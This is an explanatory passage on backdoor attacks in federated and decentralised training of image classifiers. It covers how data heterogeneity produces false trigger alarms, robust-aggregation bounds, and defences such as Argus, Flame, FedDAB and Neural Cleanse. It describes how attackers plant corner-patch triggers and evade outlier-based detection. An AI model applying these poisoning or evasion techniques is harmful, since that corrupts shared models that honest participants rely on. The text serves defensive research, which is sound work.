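# Telling Real Backdoor Triggers from False Alarms Caused by Differing Data in Collaborative Model Training

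## Backdoors and decentralised training

Collaborative training lets many participants build one machine-learning model without pooling their data. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own data, and the copies are then shared and averaged. A dishonest participant can use this exchange to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose when the input contains a small pattern called the trigger. Defenders can search the models they receive for backdoors, but the search also finds apparent triggers in models from honest participants, because their data, and therefore their models, differ from everyone else's. A defender who cannot tell the two cases apart either lets the backdoor in or excludes honest participants.

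### One round, with and without a server

In federated learning a central server runs the exchange. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google with smartphones in mind, where photographs and typed messages are plentiful and too private to collect. At the start of a round the server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current model. Each one runs gradient descent, the standard procedure that adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its errors, over its own data and sends back the result. The server then averages the returned models, parameter by parameter:

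$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w^k_{t+1}$$

Here $w^k_{t+1}$ is the model from participant $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training examples that participant holds, and $n$ is the total, so a participant with more data gets more weight.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained models often fails to give a usable model. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit recognisers on separate samples of 600 images. When the two started from different random parameters, their average performed badly. When they started from the same parameters, the average did better on the full training set than either of the two models. This is why every round begins by giving all participants the same model.

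Decentralised learning has no central server. The participants, or nodes, form a network in which each exchanges models only with its neighbours. Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) presented D-PSGD (decentralised parallel stochastic gradient descent), the algorithm that most later work builds on, in *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* They wanted to reduce traffic, because a server has to communicate with all $n$ nodes in every round, while a node in a sparse network communicates with only two or three.

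Argus, a defence in which neighbours compare the triggers they find in the same model, runs on top of D-PSGD. Its designers, Biswas, Boutet and colleagues (2026), in *Your Neighbors Know*, write the round like this. Node $i$ starts round $t$ with its own model $\theta_i^t$ and takes some gradient steps on its own data, which gives $\theta_i^{t+1/2}$. It sends that model to its neighbours and receives theirs. Then it averages:

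$$\theta_i^{t+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\, \theta_j^{t+1/2}$$

The weight $W_{ij}$ sets how much node $j$'s model counts in node $i$'s average. It is zero unless $j$ is a neighbour of $i$ or is $i$ itself, and the weights at each node add up to one. With three neighbours and equal weights, a node averages four models, including its own, at a quarter each. If the node rejects one neighbour's update, under Argus it averages the remaining three models at a third each.

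In decentralised training, each node has its own model. The models stay close because parameters spread from neighbour to neighbour, reaching nodes two links away after two rounds. No node sees all the updates. A federated learning server can compare a hundred updates and look for outliers, whereas a node with three neighbours receives only three and judges them by its own data. Biswas and colleagues argue that this is why most backdoor defences from federated learning do not carry over.

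### What a backdoor is

A backdoor has to meet two conditions. On ordinary inputs the model should behave normally, and on any input that carries the trigger it should give the target label. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, a trigger $\tau$ and a target label $t$, Biswas and colleagues write

$$\Pr[f(x) = y] \approx 1 \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[f(x \oplus \tau) = t] \approx 1,$$

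where $x \oplus \tau$ is the input with the trigger stamped on it. Clean accuracy measures the first condition and attack success rate the second.

A backdoor trigger can be a 3×3-pixel square in the bottom-right corner of an image. In a 32×32 image, it covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels, less than 1%. To plant the backdoor, the attacker pastes this patch onto some of its own training images, relabels them as, say, "horse", and trains as usual. The model learns to recognise trucks and cats from the unaltered images, and learns to associate the patch with "horse" from the altered ones. It then classifies a truck with the patch in its corner as a horse.

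In *BadNets*, Gu and colleagues (2017) planted backdoors in handwritten-digit classifiers, using either one bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom-right corner as the trigger. They checked that this corner was dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the backdoor by accident. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) moved the attack into joint training. Their attacker fully controls one or a few participants, such as phones infected with malware, and wants the backdoor to survive several rounds of averaging with honest models. In the Argus tests, the attackers preserve the backdoor by leaving their neighbours' models out of their own average, so every update they send carries it at full strength.

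Bagdasaryan and colleagues focused mostly on semantic backdoors, where the trigger is a feature already in the scene, such as cars of a particular colour, so nobody has to edit the image. Argus searches for small added patches and leaves semantic backdoors as an open problem.

### How participants' data differ

The simplest theory of joint training assumes that every participant's data are a random sample from one pool. McMahan and colleagues noted that data on phones violate this assumption, since each phone holds what its owner photographs or types. Such differences, which take several forms, are usually called heterogeneity, or non-identical (non-IID) data.

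Participants may hold the classes in different shares. *Modular Federated Learning* (Vicente et al., 2025) gives the example of identical security cameras pointed at gardens in two countries, one of which has no cacti in its gardens, so the camera there never records one. Participants may also hold the classes in the same shares but with examples that look different. Handwriting is the standard case, because people differ in stroke width and slant. *Federated Learning on Non-IID Data Silos* (2021) uses FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters sorted by writer, as a natural instance. Participants may also hold different amounts of data. *Assessing the Impacts of Imperfect Datasets on Client Selections in Federated Learning* (2026) treats this as a minor problem for choosing participants as long as the server knows the amounts. A decentralised network has no such server, and if nodes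 are weighted equally, one with fifty images counts as much as one with five thousand. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019), real data probably mix all of these differences, and how to describe real mixtures is an open question.

Experimenters mostly vary the class shares, because one number controls them. For each node they draw a set of shares $q_1, \dots, q_K$, one per class and adding up to one, from a Dirichlet distribution, whose density is proportional to

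$$\prod_{c=1}^{K} q_c^{\alpha - 1}.$$

When the Dirichlet parameter $\alpha$ is large, the density peaks where all shares are equal. When $\alpha$ is below 1, the exponent is negative and the density is highest where some shares are close to zero. *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification* (Hsu, Qi and Brown, 2019) varies $\alpha$ to control how much participants' data differ on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The resulting splits range from every participant having the same mix of classes to each holding a single class.

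A node with 500 images might look like this. The counts are invented, but they are close to what a typical draw gives.

| Class | α = ∞ | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 50 | 35 | 0 |
| Automobile | 50 | 3 | 15 |
| Bird | 50 | 105 | 1 |
| Cat | 50 | 13 | 125 |
| Deer | 50 | 200 | 30 |
| Dog | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Frog | 50 | 70 | 7 |
| Horse | 50 | 22 | 255 |
| Ship | 50 | 6 | 2 |
| Truck | 50 | 45 | 65 |

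The columns differ in the chance that two images picked at random from the same node belong to the same class. For $K$ classes, this chance is $(\alpha+1)/(K\alpha+1)$ on average. With ten classes, it is 10% at α = ∞, 25% at α = 0.5 and 36% at α = 0.25.

Values of α from different papers are not always comparable. The table follows the convention in *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), which gives every class the parameter α. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by each class's overall share. With ten equal classes, this divides α by ten, so their α = 0.5 corresponds to 0.05 under the table's convention and leaves most nodes with little beyond one or two classes. *Benchmarking Data Heterogeneity Evaluation Approaches for Personalized Federated Learning* (2024) describes another variant, in which the experimenter divides each class's images among the participants separately,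 so participants also end up with different amounts of data. Biswas and colleagues do not specify a variant, so it is safer to compare their α values with one another than with those from other papers.

### The standard Argus test

Most of the figures for neighbour checks come from one experimental setting. Biswas and colleagues connect 16 nodes so that each has exactly three neighbours, and make two of the nodes attackers. The attackers share one trigger and one target label. They poison 30% of their training images (25% on TinyImageNet) with the corner patch, which is 3×3 pixels, or 6×6 on the larger TinyImageNet images. The datasets differ a good deal in difficulty:

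| Dataset | Content | Image size | Classes | Source of heterogeneity | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Photographs | 32×32 | 10 | Dirichlet, α = ∞, 0.5 or 0.25 | 160 |
| FEMNIST | Handwritten characters | 28×28 | 62 | Differences between writers | 80 |
| TinyImageNet | Photographs | 64×64 | 200 | Dirichlet, α = 1 | 160 |

The paper runs its main comparisons with three random seeds, meaning three repeats with different random choices, and reports the mean and the spread. Some side experiments are less well supported. For example, the series that raises the number of attackers from one to five uses a single seed. The code is public, and the figures are the paper's own measurements.

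The regular network is a fairly mild choice for testing backdoor attacks. Each node has three neighbours, so there are no hubs for an attacker to take over. Syros, Yar and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks in Peer-to-Peer Federated Learning*, found that networks with a few highly connected hubs were the most vulnerable, since an attacker who controls a hub reaches many nodes directly.

The baseline for judging defences here is the oracle, a hypothetical defence that knows which nodes are attackers and rejects only their updates. Nobody could deploy it, but it gives a rough upper limit on clean accuracy with the backdoor kept out, which is what 14 honest nodes can learn together without the attackers' data. As the number of attackers rises from one to five, the oracle's accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 56.4% to 52.8%, because each additional attacker replaces an honest node.

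With no defence, the network reaches 28.3% clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, against the oracle's 48.2%. By the textbook definition, a backdoor should leave clean accuracy unchanged, but these attackers lower it. Biswas and colleagues attribute the loss to the attackers' refusal to average in anyone else's model, which pulls the network towards models that have drifted away from the rest. A defence in this setting can therefore recover accuracy as well as block the backdoor, though this would be less true against a stealthier attacker.

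### Counting hits and mistakes

Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, 100 from each of ten classes, and a model gets 600 of them right. Its clean accuracy is 60%.

To compute the attack success rate, Biswas and colleagues first exclude the 100 images that belong to the target class. Suppose the model classifies 540 of the other 900 correctly. They exclude the 360 it gets wrong, stamp the patch on the 540 and count how many the model then assigns to the target class. If it assigns 378, the attack success rate is 378/540, or 70%. Excluding the existing mistakes matters with models this weak, because some ordinary errors produce the target label by chance and would otherwise count as successful attacks. Both measures are averages over the honest nodes.

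The other measures count updates. With 14 honest nodes and three neighbours each, 42 updates arrive at honest nodes in a round. If the two attackers are not neighbours of each other, 6 of those are malicious and 36 honest. Imagine a detector that rejects 5 of the malicious ones and 3 of the honest ones:

- the true positive rate, the share of malicious updates that it rejects, is 5/6, or 83%;
- the false positive rate, the share of honest updates that it rejects, is 3/36, or 8%;
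- the rejection rate, the share of all updates that it rejects, is 8/42, or 19%.

The oracle rejects 6 of the 42 updates, so the ideal rejection rate here is about 14%, and a detector that rejects nothing scores worse than one that rejects at that rate. The false positive rate in the example is only 8%, yet 3 of the 8 rejected updates came from honest nodes, because honest updates outnumber malicious ones six to one.

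Both kinds of mistake do harm. A node that accepts a malicious update mixes a quarter of the attacker's model into its own, then sends the result to its neighbours in the next round. In one undefended run, a single attacker among 16 nodes pushed the average attack success rate at honest nodes to about 60%. A node that rejects an honest update loses what it would have learnt from that neighbour's data. With identical data the loss is modest, because the other neighbours hold much the same images. With data like that in the right-hand column of the table above, the rejected node may hold most of the horse images in the neighbourhood. Anything learnt further out in the network on that side also has to arrive by a longer route. If every node rejects every update, as Biswas and colleagues point out, joint learning fails altogether and each node is left with its own data.

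## Why honest updates look suspicious when data differ

A defender who compares updates has to judge whether an unusual one comes from an attacker or from an honest node with unusual data.

### How a common class pulls a model

Take the node from the α = 0.25 column of the earlier table, where 255 of the 500 images show horses. Its classifier computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The last layer of most networks also adds a fixed number, the bias, to each class's score, whatever the image. If the node trains with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, one step of gradient descent changes the bias of class $c$ by

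$$\Delta b_c = \eta\,(s_c - \bar p_c).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $s_c$ is the share of class $c$ in the node's data, and $\bar p_c$ is the average probability the model currently gives class $c$ on those images.

Suppose training has just begun and the model gives every class a probability of 10%. Horses make up 51% of the node's data, so the horse bias rises by 0.41η, while the cat bias rises by 0.15η. The airplane and dog biases fall by 0.10η because the node has no images of either. After this step the model leans towards "horse" on every image, including trucks and ships. The next step shifts the biases in the same direction by slightly less. A node with 50 images of each class would have left all ten biases unchanged.

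The updates differ in both size and direction. For the horse node, the ten changes form a vector of length 0.49η. For the node in the α = 0.5 column, where deer make up 40% of the images, the length is 0.37η. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For these two nodes it is −0.18, so their updates move the model in slightly opposed directions, although both nodes are honest.

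The other layers move as well. Horses and cats make up 76% of the horse node's images, so it trains mostly on recognising those two, and it has no airplane images to correct the model's mistakes on that class. Taking several gradient steps before each exchange makes the shift larger, and averaging with neighbours then undoes part of it. The shift shrinks as the model improves. If the model recognised all the node's images with near certainty, $\bar p_c$ would nearly equal $s_c$ and the biases would barely move.

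A backdoor attack pushes a model towards the attacker's target class, and an honest node's model can similarly shift towards the most common class in its data. Biswas and colleagues point out that a neighbour can mistake the honest node's shift for a backdoor targeting that class, which produces a false trigger.

### Rejecting the odd one out

Many defences for federated learning assume that malicious updates are the outliers, because an attacker trains for both ordinary accuracy and the backdoor, and the backdoor goal should move its update away from the honest ones. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Coward*, call these defences passive, because the server only inspects what participants send and does not intervene in training. Some defences look for updates at an unusual distance from the others, and some for updates at an unusual angle. FoolsGold instead flags updates that are too alike,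 on the assumption that several attackers are working towards the same goal.

Krum and its variant Multi-Krum measure distance. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, define the score of update $x_i$ as

$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in C_i} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2,$$

where $C_i$ is the set of other updates closest to $x_i$. Krum keeps only the update with the lowest score. Multi-Krum drops the highest-scoring updates and averages the rest.

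Suppose each update is a single number and a node has four of them, counting its own. The rule drops one update and scores each against its two closest. (For four updates and one attacker, Krum's standard setting uses only the single closest update. The same update then gets the highest score in both cases below.)

| Case | Sender | Update | Squared distances to the two closest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
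| Similar data | Honest | 0.9 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| | Honest | 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| | Honest | 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| | Malicious | 2.0 | 0.81 + 1.00 | **1.81** |
| Different data | Honest | 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.25 | 0.26 |
| | Honest | 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.16 | 0.17 |
| | Malicious | 1.5 | 0.16 + 0.25 | 0.41 |
| | Honest | 3.0 | 2.25 + 3.61 | **5.86** |

With similar data, Multi-Krum drops the attacker, and the remaining three updates average 1.0, the same as the honest average. Without the defence, the average would have been 1.25. With different data, Multi-Krum drops the honest update of 3.0 and keeps the attacker. The honest average is 1.7, but Multi-Krum returns 1.2 and plain averaging of all four updates returns 1.65, so the node would have done better with no defence.

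Karimireddy and colleagues found the same effect in training runs with no attacker. Twenty participants trained a model on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, in which each class had fewer examples than the one before. When the participants' data came from the same distribution, plain averaging, Krum and two median-based defences all reached between 97.7% and 98.8% accuracy. When the data differed between participants, plain averaging stayed at 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9% and the median-based defences to 80.4% and 82.6%. Karimireddy and colleagues interpret these lower accuracies to mean that the model learnt only the two or three most common classes. These defences favour typical updates, but no participant's data was typical of the whole dataset.

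An attacker can exploit this without sending unusual updates. In the mimic attack from the same paper, 5 of 25 participants copy the update of one honest participant. With differing data, Krum's accuracy fell to 37.3%, compared with 92.7% for plain averaging. The copies are identical to an honest update, so comparing updates cannot show which ones are fake. They do harm by giving extra weight to one participant's data. The attack lowers accuracy but does not plant a backdoor.

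As a remedy, Karimireddy and colleagues propose bucketing, in which the server averages the updates in small random groups before it applies a rule such as Krum. With groups of two, Krum recovered to 93.3% in the test without attackers, but only to 53.2% under the mimic attack. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) points out that bucketing cannot guarantee that the group averages are more alike than the original updates, and that in the worst case it multiplies the malicious share by the group size. Both weaknesses matter in a small neighbourhood. With four updates and one attacker, pairing leaves two averages, one of which contains the attacker's update.

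Distance can still expose attackers who ignore honest updates. Biswas and colleagues think Multi-Krum succeeded on two of their datasets because such attackers drifted away from the honest updates.

### Where the attacker's update falls

Li and colleagues tested the outlier assumption by plotting every participant's updates. They divided CIFAR-10 among 100 participants with α = 0.3, which made both the class shares and the amounts of data uneven. In each round, a server picked 10 participants at random. One participant was an attacker that used a small pixel pattern as its trigger and class 0 as its target.

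The attacker's updates were, on average, slightly smaller than those of most honest participants. When Li and colleagues plotted the last layer of each model along its two main directions of variation, the attacker's models fell in the middle in both direction and distance. The models at the extremes came from honest participants, some of whom held a lot of data with very uneven classes. The detector also most often misjudged honest participants with larger and more variable updates. This evidence comes from plots of one attacker in one setting, but the detection rates in the same paper are consistent with it.

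The table gives the rates for Flame, a defence that groups updates by angle and discards those far from the main group. In each test, one of the ten participants in a round was an attacker. EMNIST is a set of handwritten characters, and CIFAR-100 is a 100-class version of CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | α | Malicious updates rejected | Honest updates rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 99% | 33.4% |
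| | 0.6 | 69% | 36.8% |
| | 0.3 | 62% | 37.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9 | 97% | 22.6% |
| | 0.6 | 95% | 22.8% |
| | 0.3 | 5% | 32.8% |
| EMNIST | 0.9 | 100% | 22.0% |
| | 0.6 | 97% | 22.3% |
| | 0.3 | 9% | 32.1% |

Multi-Krum's detection rates are within seven points of these throughout. On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate under Flame rose from 9.9% at α = 0.9 to 88.5% at α = 0.3.

The two columns of percentages are linked because the total number of updates Flame rejected per round stayed the same. On CIFAR-100 the total was three, made up of 0.97 malicious and about 2.03 honest updates at α = 0.9, and 0.05 malicious and 2.95 honest updates at α = 0.3. The total was also three on EMNIST, and four on CIFAR-10. Rejecting three updates at random would catch the attacker 30% of the time, so a rate of 5% means that the attacker's update looked more normal under Flame's test than most honest ones.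 The false positive rate is misleading on its own here, since it rises by only about ten points while the defence stops working.

A careful attacker can also hide when data are less uneven. Li and colleagues tested attackers with a fainter trigger and half the usual learning rate, in the mild default setting of α = 0.9. On CIFAR-10, Flame caught at most 30.5% of these attackers' updates. Li and colleagues measured all of these figures themselves and use them to argue for their alternative defence, described below.

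### Why the updates alone cannot settle it

Better ways to measure distance would not remove the difficulty altogether. Karimireddy and colleagues put the problem in general terms: an unusual update may be an attack, which the server should ignore, or a valuable source of specialised data, which it should use, and the server cannot tell which. The argument is easiest to follow with the four numbers from the second case above, 1.0, 1.1, 1.5 and 3.0. It has four premises:

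1. The defender's rule takes the updates as its only input. Any rule will do, including one that makes random choices.
2. An honest node could hold data so unusual that training on them produces 3.0.
3. An attacker could also send 3.0, since it can send any number it likes.
4. The other three nodes send 1.0, 1.1 and 1.5 whoever sent the 3.0.

The rule receives the same four numbers whether the sender of 3.0 is honest or malicious, so it gives the same answer, or the same odds of each answer, in both cases. Keeping 3.0 is a mistake if the sender is malicious, and rejecting it is a mistake if the sender is honest.

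In the same example, suppose the defender knows that exactly one sender is malicious. If it is the sender of 1.5, the honest average is 1.7. If it is the sender of 3.0, the honest average is 1.2. Any number the rule returns is at least 0.25 away from the honest average in one of these cases, and the midpoint, 1.45, limits the error to 0.25 in both. If the unusual update is 9.0 instead of 3.0, the two possible honest averages are 3.7 and 1.2, and the unavoidable error grows to 1.25.

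Differences in data affect the second premise. If all nodes drew their data from one pool and trained on enough of it, honest updates would lie close together, and a value of 3.0 would itself be evidence of an attack. A defender who knew that honest updates never differ by more than 0.2 could safely reject it. When the data can differ more, an honest node could plausibly send a wider range of updates, which gives an attacker more room.

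The third premise needs more care for a backdoor, because the attacker's model is indistinguishable only if it matches one that an honest node could have sent, backdoor included. This can happen if, for example, a node's horse pictures all come from one photographer who stamps a small logo in the bottom-right corner. Even though the node trains honestly, its model learns to classify images with the logo as horses, just as an attacker's model would.

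The model from a node that merely has many horse images leans towards "horse" on all images, whereas a backdoored model switches to "horse" when the patch appears. Running both models on images with the patch shows the difference, but measuring only the length and direction of each update misses it. The argument therefore rules out a perfect detector, but not tests that examine what a model does with particular inputs, such as searching it for a trigger.

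### How large the unavoidable error is

Two papers formalise the argument as lower bounds that hold for every possible training algorithm. In both, a central server tries to minimise the average loss of the honest participants, while Byzantine participants may send it anything, through malice or malfunction.

Karimireddy and colleagues measure heterogeneity by $\zeta^2$, a limit on the average squared distance between an honest participant's gradient and the mean honest gradient. With a malicious share $\delta$, they prove that some training problems leave every algorithm with an error of at least

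$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{\delta\,\zeta^2}{\mu}\right).$$

The symbol $\Omega$ means "at least this much, up to a constant factor", and $\mu$ is the minimum curvature of the bowl-shaped loss functions in the proof. The error disappears if there are no attackers or all honest gradients agree, but more rounds of training do not reduce it. The algorithm that Karimireddy and colleagues propose matches the bound, so nobody can raise the bound by more than a constant factor under these assumptions.

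A fixed limit such as $\zeta^2$ fails for some simple problems. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, give an example with one parameter $\theta$ and two honest participants. The first has gradient $\theta$ and the second always has gradient 0. Their mean gradient is $\theta/2$ and the average squared distance from it is $\theta^2/4$, which grows without limit as $\theta$ grows. Allouah and colleagues therefore let the disagreement grow with the mean gradient:

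$$\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{i\in\mathcal H}\lVert \nabla L_i - \nabla L_{\mathcal H}\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert\nabla L_{\mathcal H}\rVert^2.$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of honest participants, $L_i$ is the loss of participant $i$, and $L_{\mathcal H}$ is the average honest loss. $G$ measures the disagreement that remains at the best model for the honest group, and $B$ measures how fast disagreement grows away from that model. The two-participant example fits with $G = 0$ and $B = 1$.

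With $f$ malicious participants out of $n$, they prove that an algorithm can guarantee an error $\varepsilon$ only if

$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \varepsilon \ge \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\cdot G^2.$$

The first condition limits the share of attackers any algorithm can withstand to the familiar one half when $B^2 = 0$, a third when $B^2 = 1$ and a quarter when $B^2 = 2$. The second condition sets a minimum error even when the share of attackers is below that limit. With one attacker among four participants, the fraction in the middle is 1/2 when $B^2 = 0$, 1 when $B^2 = 1$ and 10 when $B^2 = 1.9$, and no guarantee is possible at $B^2 = 2$.

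The proof has the same structure as the example with four numbers. Allouah and colleagues divide the participants into three groups. The first $f$ participants have losses that are lowest at a point $z$, and the last $f$ have losses that are lowest at 0. The middle group's losses are also lowest at 0 but are much flatter. In one scenario the last group is malicious, and in the other the first group is. All participants behave identically in both scenarios, so any algorithm returns the same model in both, and that model fits the honest participants poorly in at least one of them. The flatter the middle group's losses, the less they affect which model fits the honest participants best, and the further apart $z$ and 0 can be without breaking the limit on heterogeneity. Once the attackers' share reaches $1/(2+B^2)$, that distance can be arbitrarily large.

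These theorems assume a central server, so applying them to a neighbourhood of four nodes is only an illustration. For decentralised training, Karimireddy and colleagues point to *Collaborative Learning in the Jungle* (El-Mhamdi and colleagues, 2021). Its method tolerates the maximum possible number of Byzantine participants in its setting, where communication is asynchronous and the network can have any shape. Karimireddy and colleagues note that the paper gives no convergence rate.

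The bounds also concern a different threat from backdoors. They limit how well the final model can perform on the honest participants' data overall, and Karimireddy and colleagues state that they focus on overall accuracy. A successful backdoor barely changes the loss on ordinary images, so a model could reach the smallest error the bounds allow and still contain a backdoor. A positive minimum error also does not mean that a backdoor must get through. Only the reasoning behind the bounds applies to backdoors, with the qualification about the photographer's logo.

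### Information that gets round the limit

Each way around the limit drops one of the assumptions behind it. If the server holds all the training data, as it may when a company spreads a computation over rented machines, it doesn't have to trust participants about what their data look like. Karimireddy and colleagues cite several methods that work this way, but none of them suits training on private data.

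Another way is to assume that one model can fit everybody's data. A network with far more parameters than it needs may reduce every honest participant's loss to its minimum at the same time. Honest gradients then shrink to zero at the same point, which corresponds to $G = 0$ above, and honest updates disagree less as training goes on. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that under this condition, with few enough attackers, training converges to the true optimum. An attacker who keeps sending updates that point elsewhere becomes easier to spot towards the end. The condition offers less protection early in training, when honest updates still differ.

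Alternatively, Li and colleagues propose planting a harmless backdoor in the shared model and checking whether it survives each participant's training. The method relies on their finding that planting a second backdoor with a different target label weakens the first. Before each round, the server trains the harmless backdoor, called a watermark, into the model using images unrelated to the task, such as handwritten characters for a classifier of photographs. The watermark mostly survives honest training, but an attacker's training tends to erase it. The server rejects any returned model that gives the watermark's label on fewer than 5% of the watermarked images.

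In the nine settings of the table above, this test rejected 98% to 100% of malicious updates and 1.6% to 9.6% of honest ones. Uneven data still cause false alarms because training on very skewed data can also erase the watermark. On CIFAR-10, the false positive rate rose from 3.9% at α = 0.9 to 9.6% at α = 0.3. An attacker who guessed the watermark's label anew each round and planted a copy cut the true positive rate to 62.5%, but the conflict weakened the attacker's own backdoor, which reached only a 22.9% success rate in the shared model.

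The method depends on a server that prepares the starting model for everyone. In a decentralised network, each node starts from its own average, so a watermark from one neighbour would be diluted by the time it reached the next node. Argus gets its extra information from the several nodes that receive the same model.

### Training honest nodes to agree

The opposite approach still compares updates but makes honest ones more alike, so that attackers stand out again. It tries to lower the heterogeneity that appears in the bounds. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) present one version, FedDAB, in *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*.

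During local training, each participant passes its images through three models: the shared model from the server, its own model from the previous round, and the one it is training now. For each image, the layers before the final classifier produce a list of numbers, the representation. Write $z_g$, $z_{\text{prev}}$ and $z$ for the three representations. Training adds a penalty to the usual loss, and one half of the penalty is

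$$-\log \frac{e^{\cos(z_g,\,z)}}{e^{\cos(z_g,\,z)} + e^{\cos(z_{\text{prev}},\,z)}}.$$

This half of the penalty is small when the current representation points the same way as the shared model's and large when it points the same way as the participant's old one. If its cosine similarity is 0.9 with the shared model's representation and 0.5 with the old one, the penalty is 0.51. If the two values are swapped, it is 0.91. The other half applies the same idea to distances, so that representations agree in size too. A participant whose data is mostly horses can still learn about horses, but it is penalized for moving far from the shared model.

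The server then scores every update in two ways. The direction score is the average cosine similarity between the update and all the others. The sign score measures how often the 30% of parameters that changed most in the update moved in the same direction, up or down, as the majority of participants, with the last three rounds included. The server rejects an update if either score is more than one standard deviation from the median. It scales down any remaining update that is longer than the median length.

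Zhang and colleagues tested this with 20 participants and four backdoor attacks. They measured what each part contributes on CIFAR-100, with 30% of the participants malicious. The figures are attack success rates averaged over the four attacks, and the middle two columns are averages of the paper's separate results.

| Checks and training | α = 1.0 | α = 0.5 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction check | 2.5% | 27.9% | 15.21% |
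| Direction check and penalty in training | 2.0% | 16.4% | 9.18% |
| Both checks (sign check on all parameters) | 1.8% | 6.5% | 4.14% |
| Both checks (sign check on all parameters) and penalty | 0.9% | 2.2% | 1.52% |

In the first row, comparing update directions works at α = 1.0 but lets more than a quarter of attacks through at α = 0.5. Adding a penalty to local training that makes honest updates more alike reduces that share by about two-fifths. Adding the sign check reduces it by more than three-quarters without changing how honest participants train. When the sign check covers only the half of the parameters that changed most, the average share over both values of α is 1.21% without the penalty and 0.84% with it, so the penalty adds little to a well-chosen check.

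The full method also resisted attacks when the data were much more uneven. At α = 0.1, with 20% to 40% of participants malicious, the attack success rate stayed below 6% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But the model was less accurate on images carrying the trigger. With 30% malicious participants and a plain backdoor attack, it correctly classified 33.4% of these images on CIFAR-100 at α = 0.1, compared with 41.9% at α = 0.5.

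In a separate test without attackers, the penalty brought honest updates closer together in both size and direction, which supports Zhang and colleagues' explanation for the gains. Their proven limit on how far the server's average can stray from the honest one still grows with heterogeneity, as the lower bounds suggest it should. The proof also requires that fewer than a third of the participants are malicious. In their tests, the defence still worked when 50% were malicious, but the average attack success rate rose to about 14% at 70%. On a set of short text messages, the rate reached about 40% with only 30% malicious.

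None of the three measures in these tests counts the honest updates that the server rejects, which is a serious gap for a method with such a strict cut-off. If honest scores followed a bell curve, about a third of them would lie more than one standard deviation from the median on each check, and a node with unusual data would be among the most likely to be rejected. The four attacks also don't include one where the attacker adds the same penalty to its own training, which would draw its update towards the others too. All the results come from the paper that proposes the method. The method also relies on a server to supply the shared model to which everyone conforms, and a decentralised network has no server to do this.

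## Recovering a possible trigger from a neighbour's model

A node that receives a neighbour's model can run it on any input, so it can search for a trigger by changing images and recording which changes force a particular answer. The resulting pattern is only a candidate trigger, because many models without a backdoor also yield one.

### Searching label by label

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the approach for a defender who has one finished model and some clean images. With a backdoor, a small change is enough to make the model give any image the target label. For example, changing nine corner pixels makes it label a truck, a cat or a ship "horse", while making it label the truck or the cat "ship" should take a much larger change. The defender therefore looks for the smallest change that forces each label and checks whether one label needs a far smaller change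 than the others.

For a label $t$, the search adjusts a mask $m$, which sets how much of each pixel to replace, and a pattern $\Delta$, which supplies the new values:

$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\sum_x \ell\big(f((1-m)\odot x + m\odot\Delta),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The loss $\ell$ is small when the model outputs $t$ for the altered image. The sum of the mask's entries, $\lVert m\rVert_1$, is the number of replaced pixels if every entry is 0 or 1, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the search penalises large masks.

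The defender compares the labels using the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of a value from the median, as *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes. Suppose nine labels of a ten-class model need masks of 52, 55, 58, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70 and 75 pixels, and "horse" needs 9. The median is 61 and the median absolute deviation is 6.5. The "horse" mask is 8 deviations below the median and the next smallest is only 1.4 below, so the defender concludes that the model has a backdoor with "horse" as its target.

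This test assumes that all labels in an honest model are about equally hard to force. That is reasonable for a model trained on balanced data, but a node with mostly horse images can send a model in which "horse" is much easier to force than any other label.

The search is also slow because it runs a separate optimisation for each label. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) reports that the computation grows in proportion to the number of classes. One early alternative, the STS scanner described in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), avoids the loop over labels by looking for a single pattern that makes the model's output nearly the same for all images, whatever that output is.

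A slow check is acceptable for a defender with one downloaded model, but joint training repeats the check for every update in every round. In *DeTrigger*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2024) timed a federated learning round with 50 participants. Their method took about 0.71 seconds, while Neural Cleanse took 251 times as long, or roughly three minutes.

### Reading the trigger from gradients

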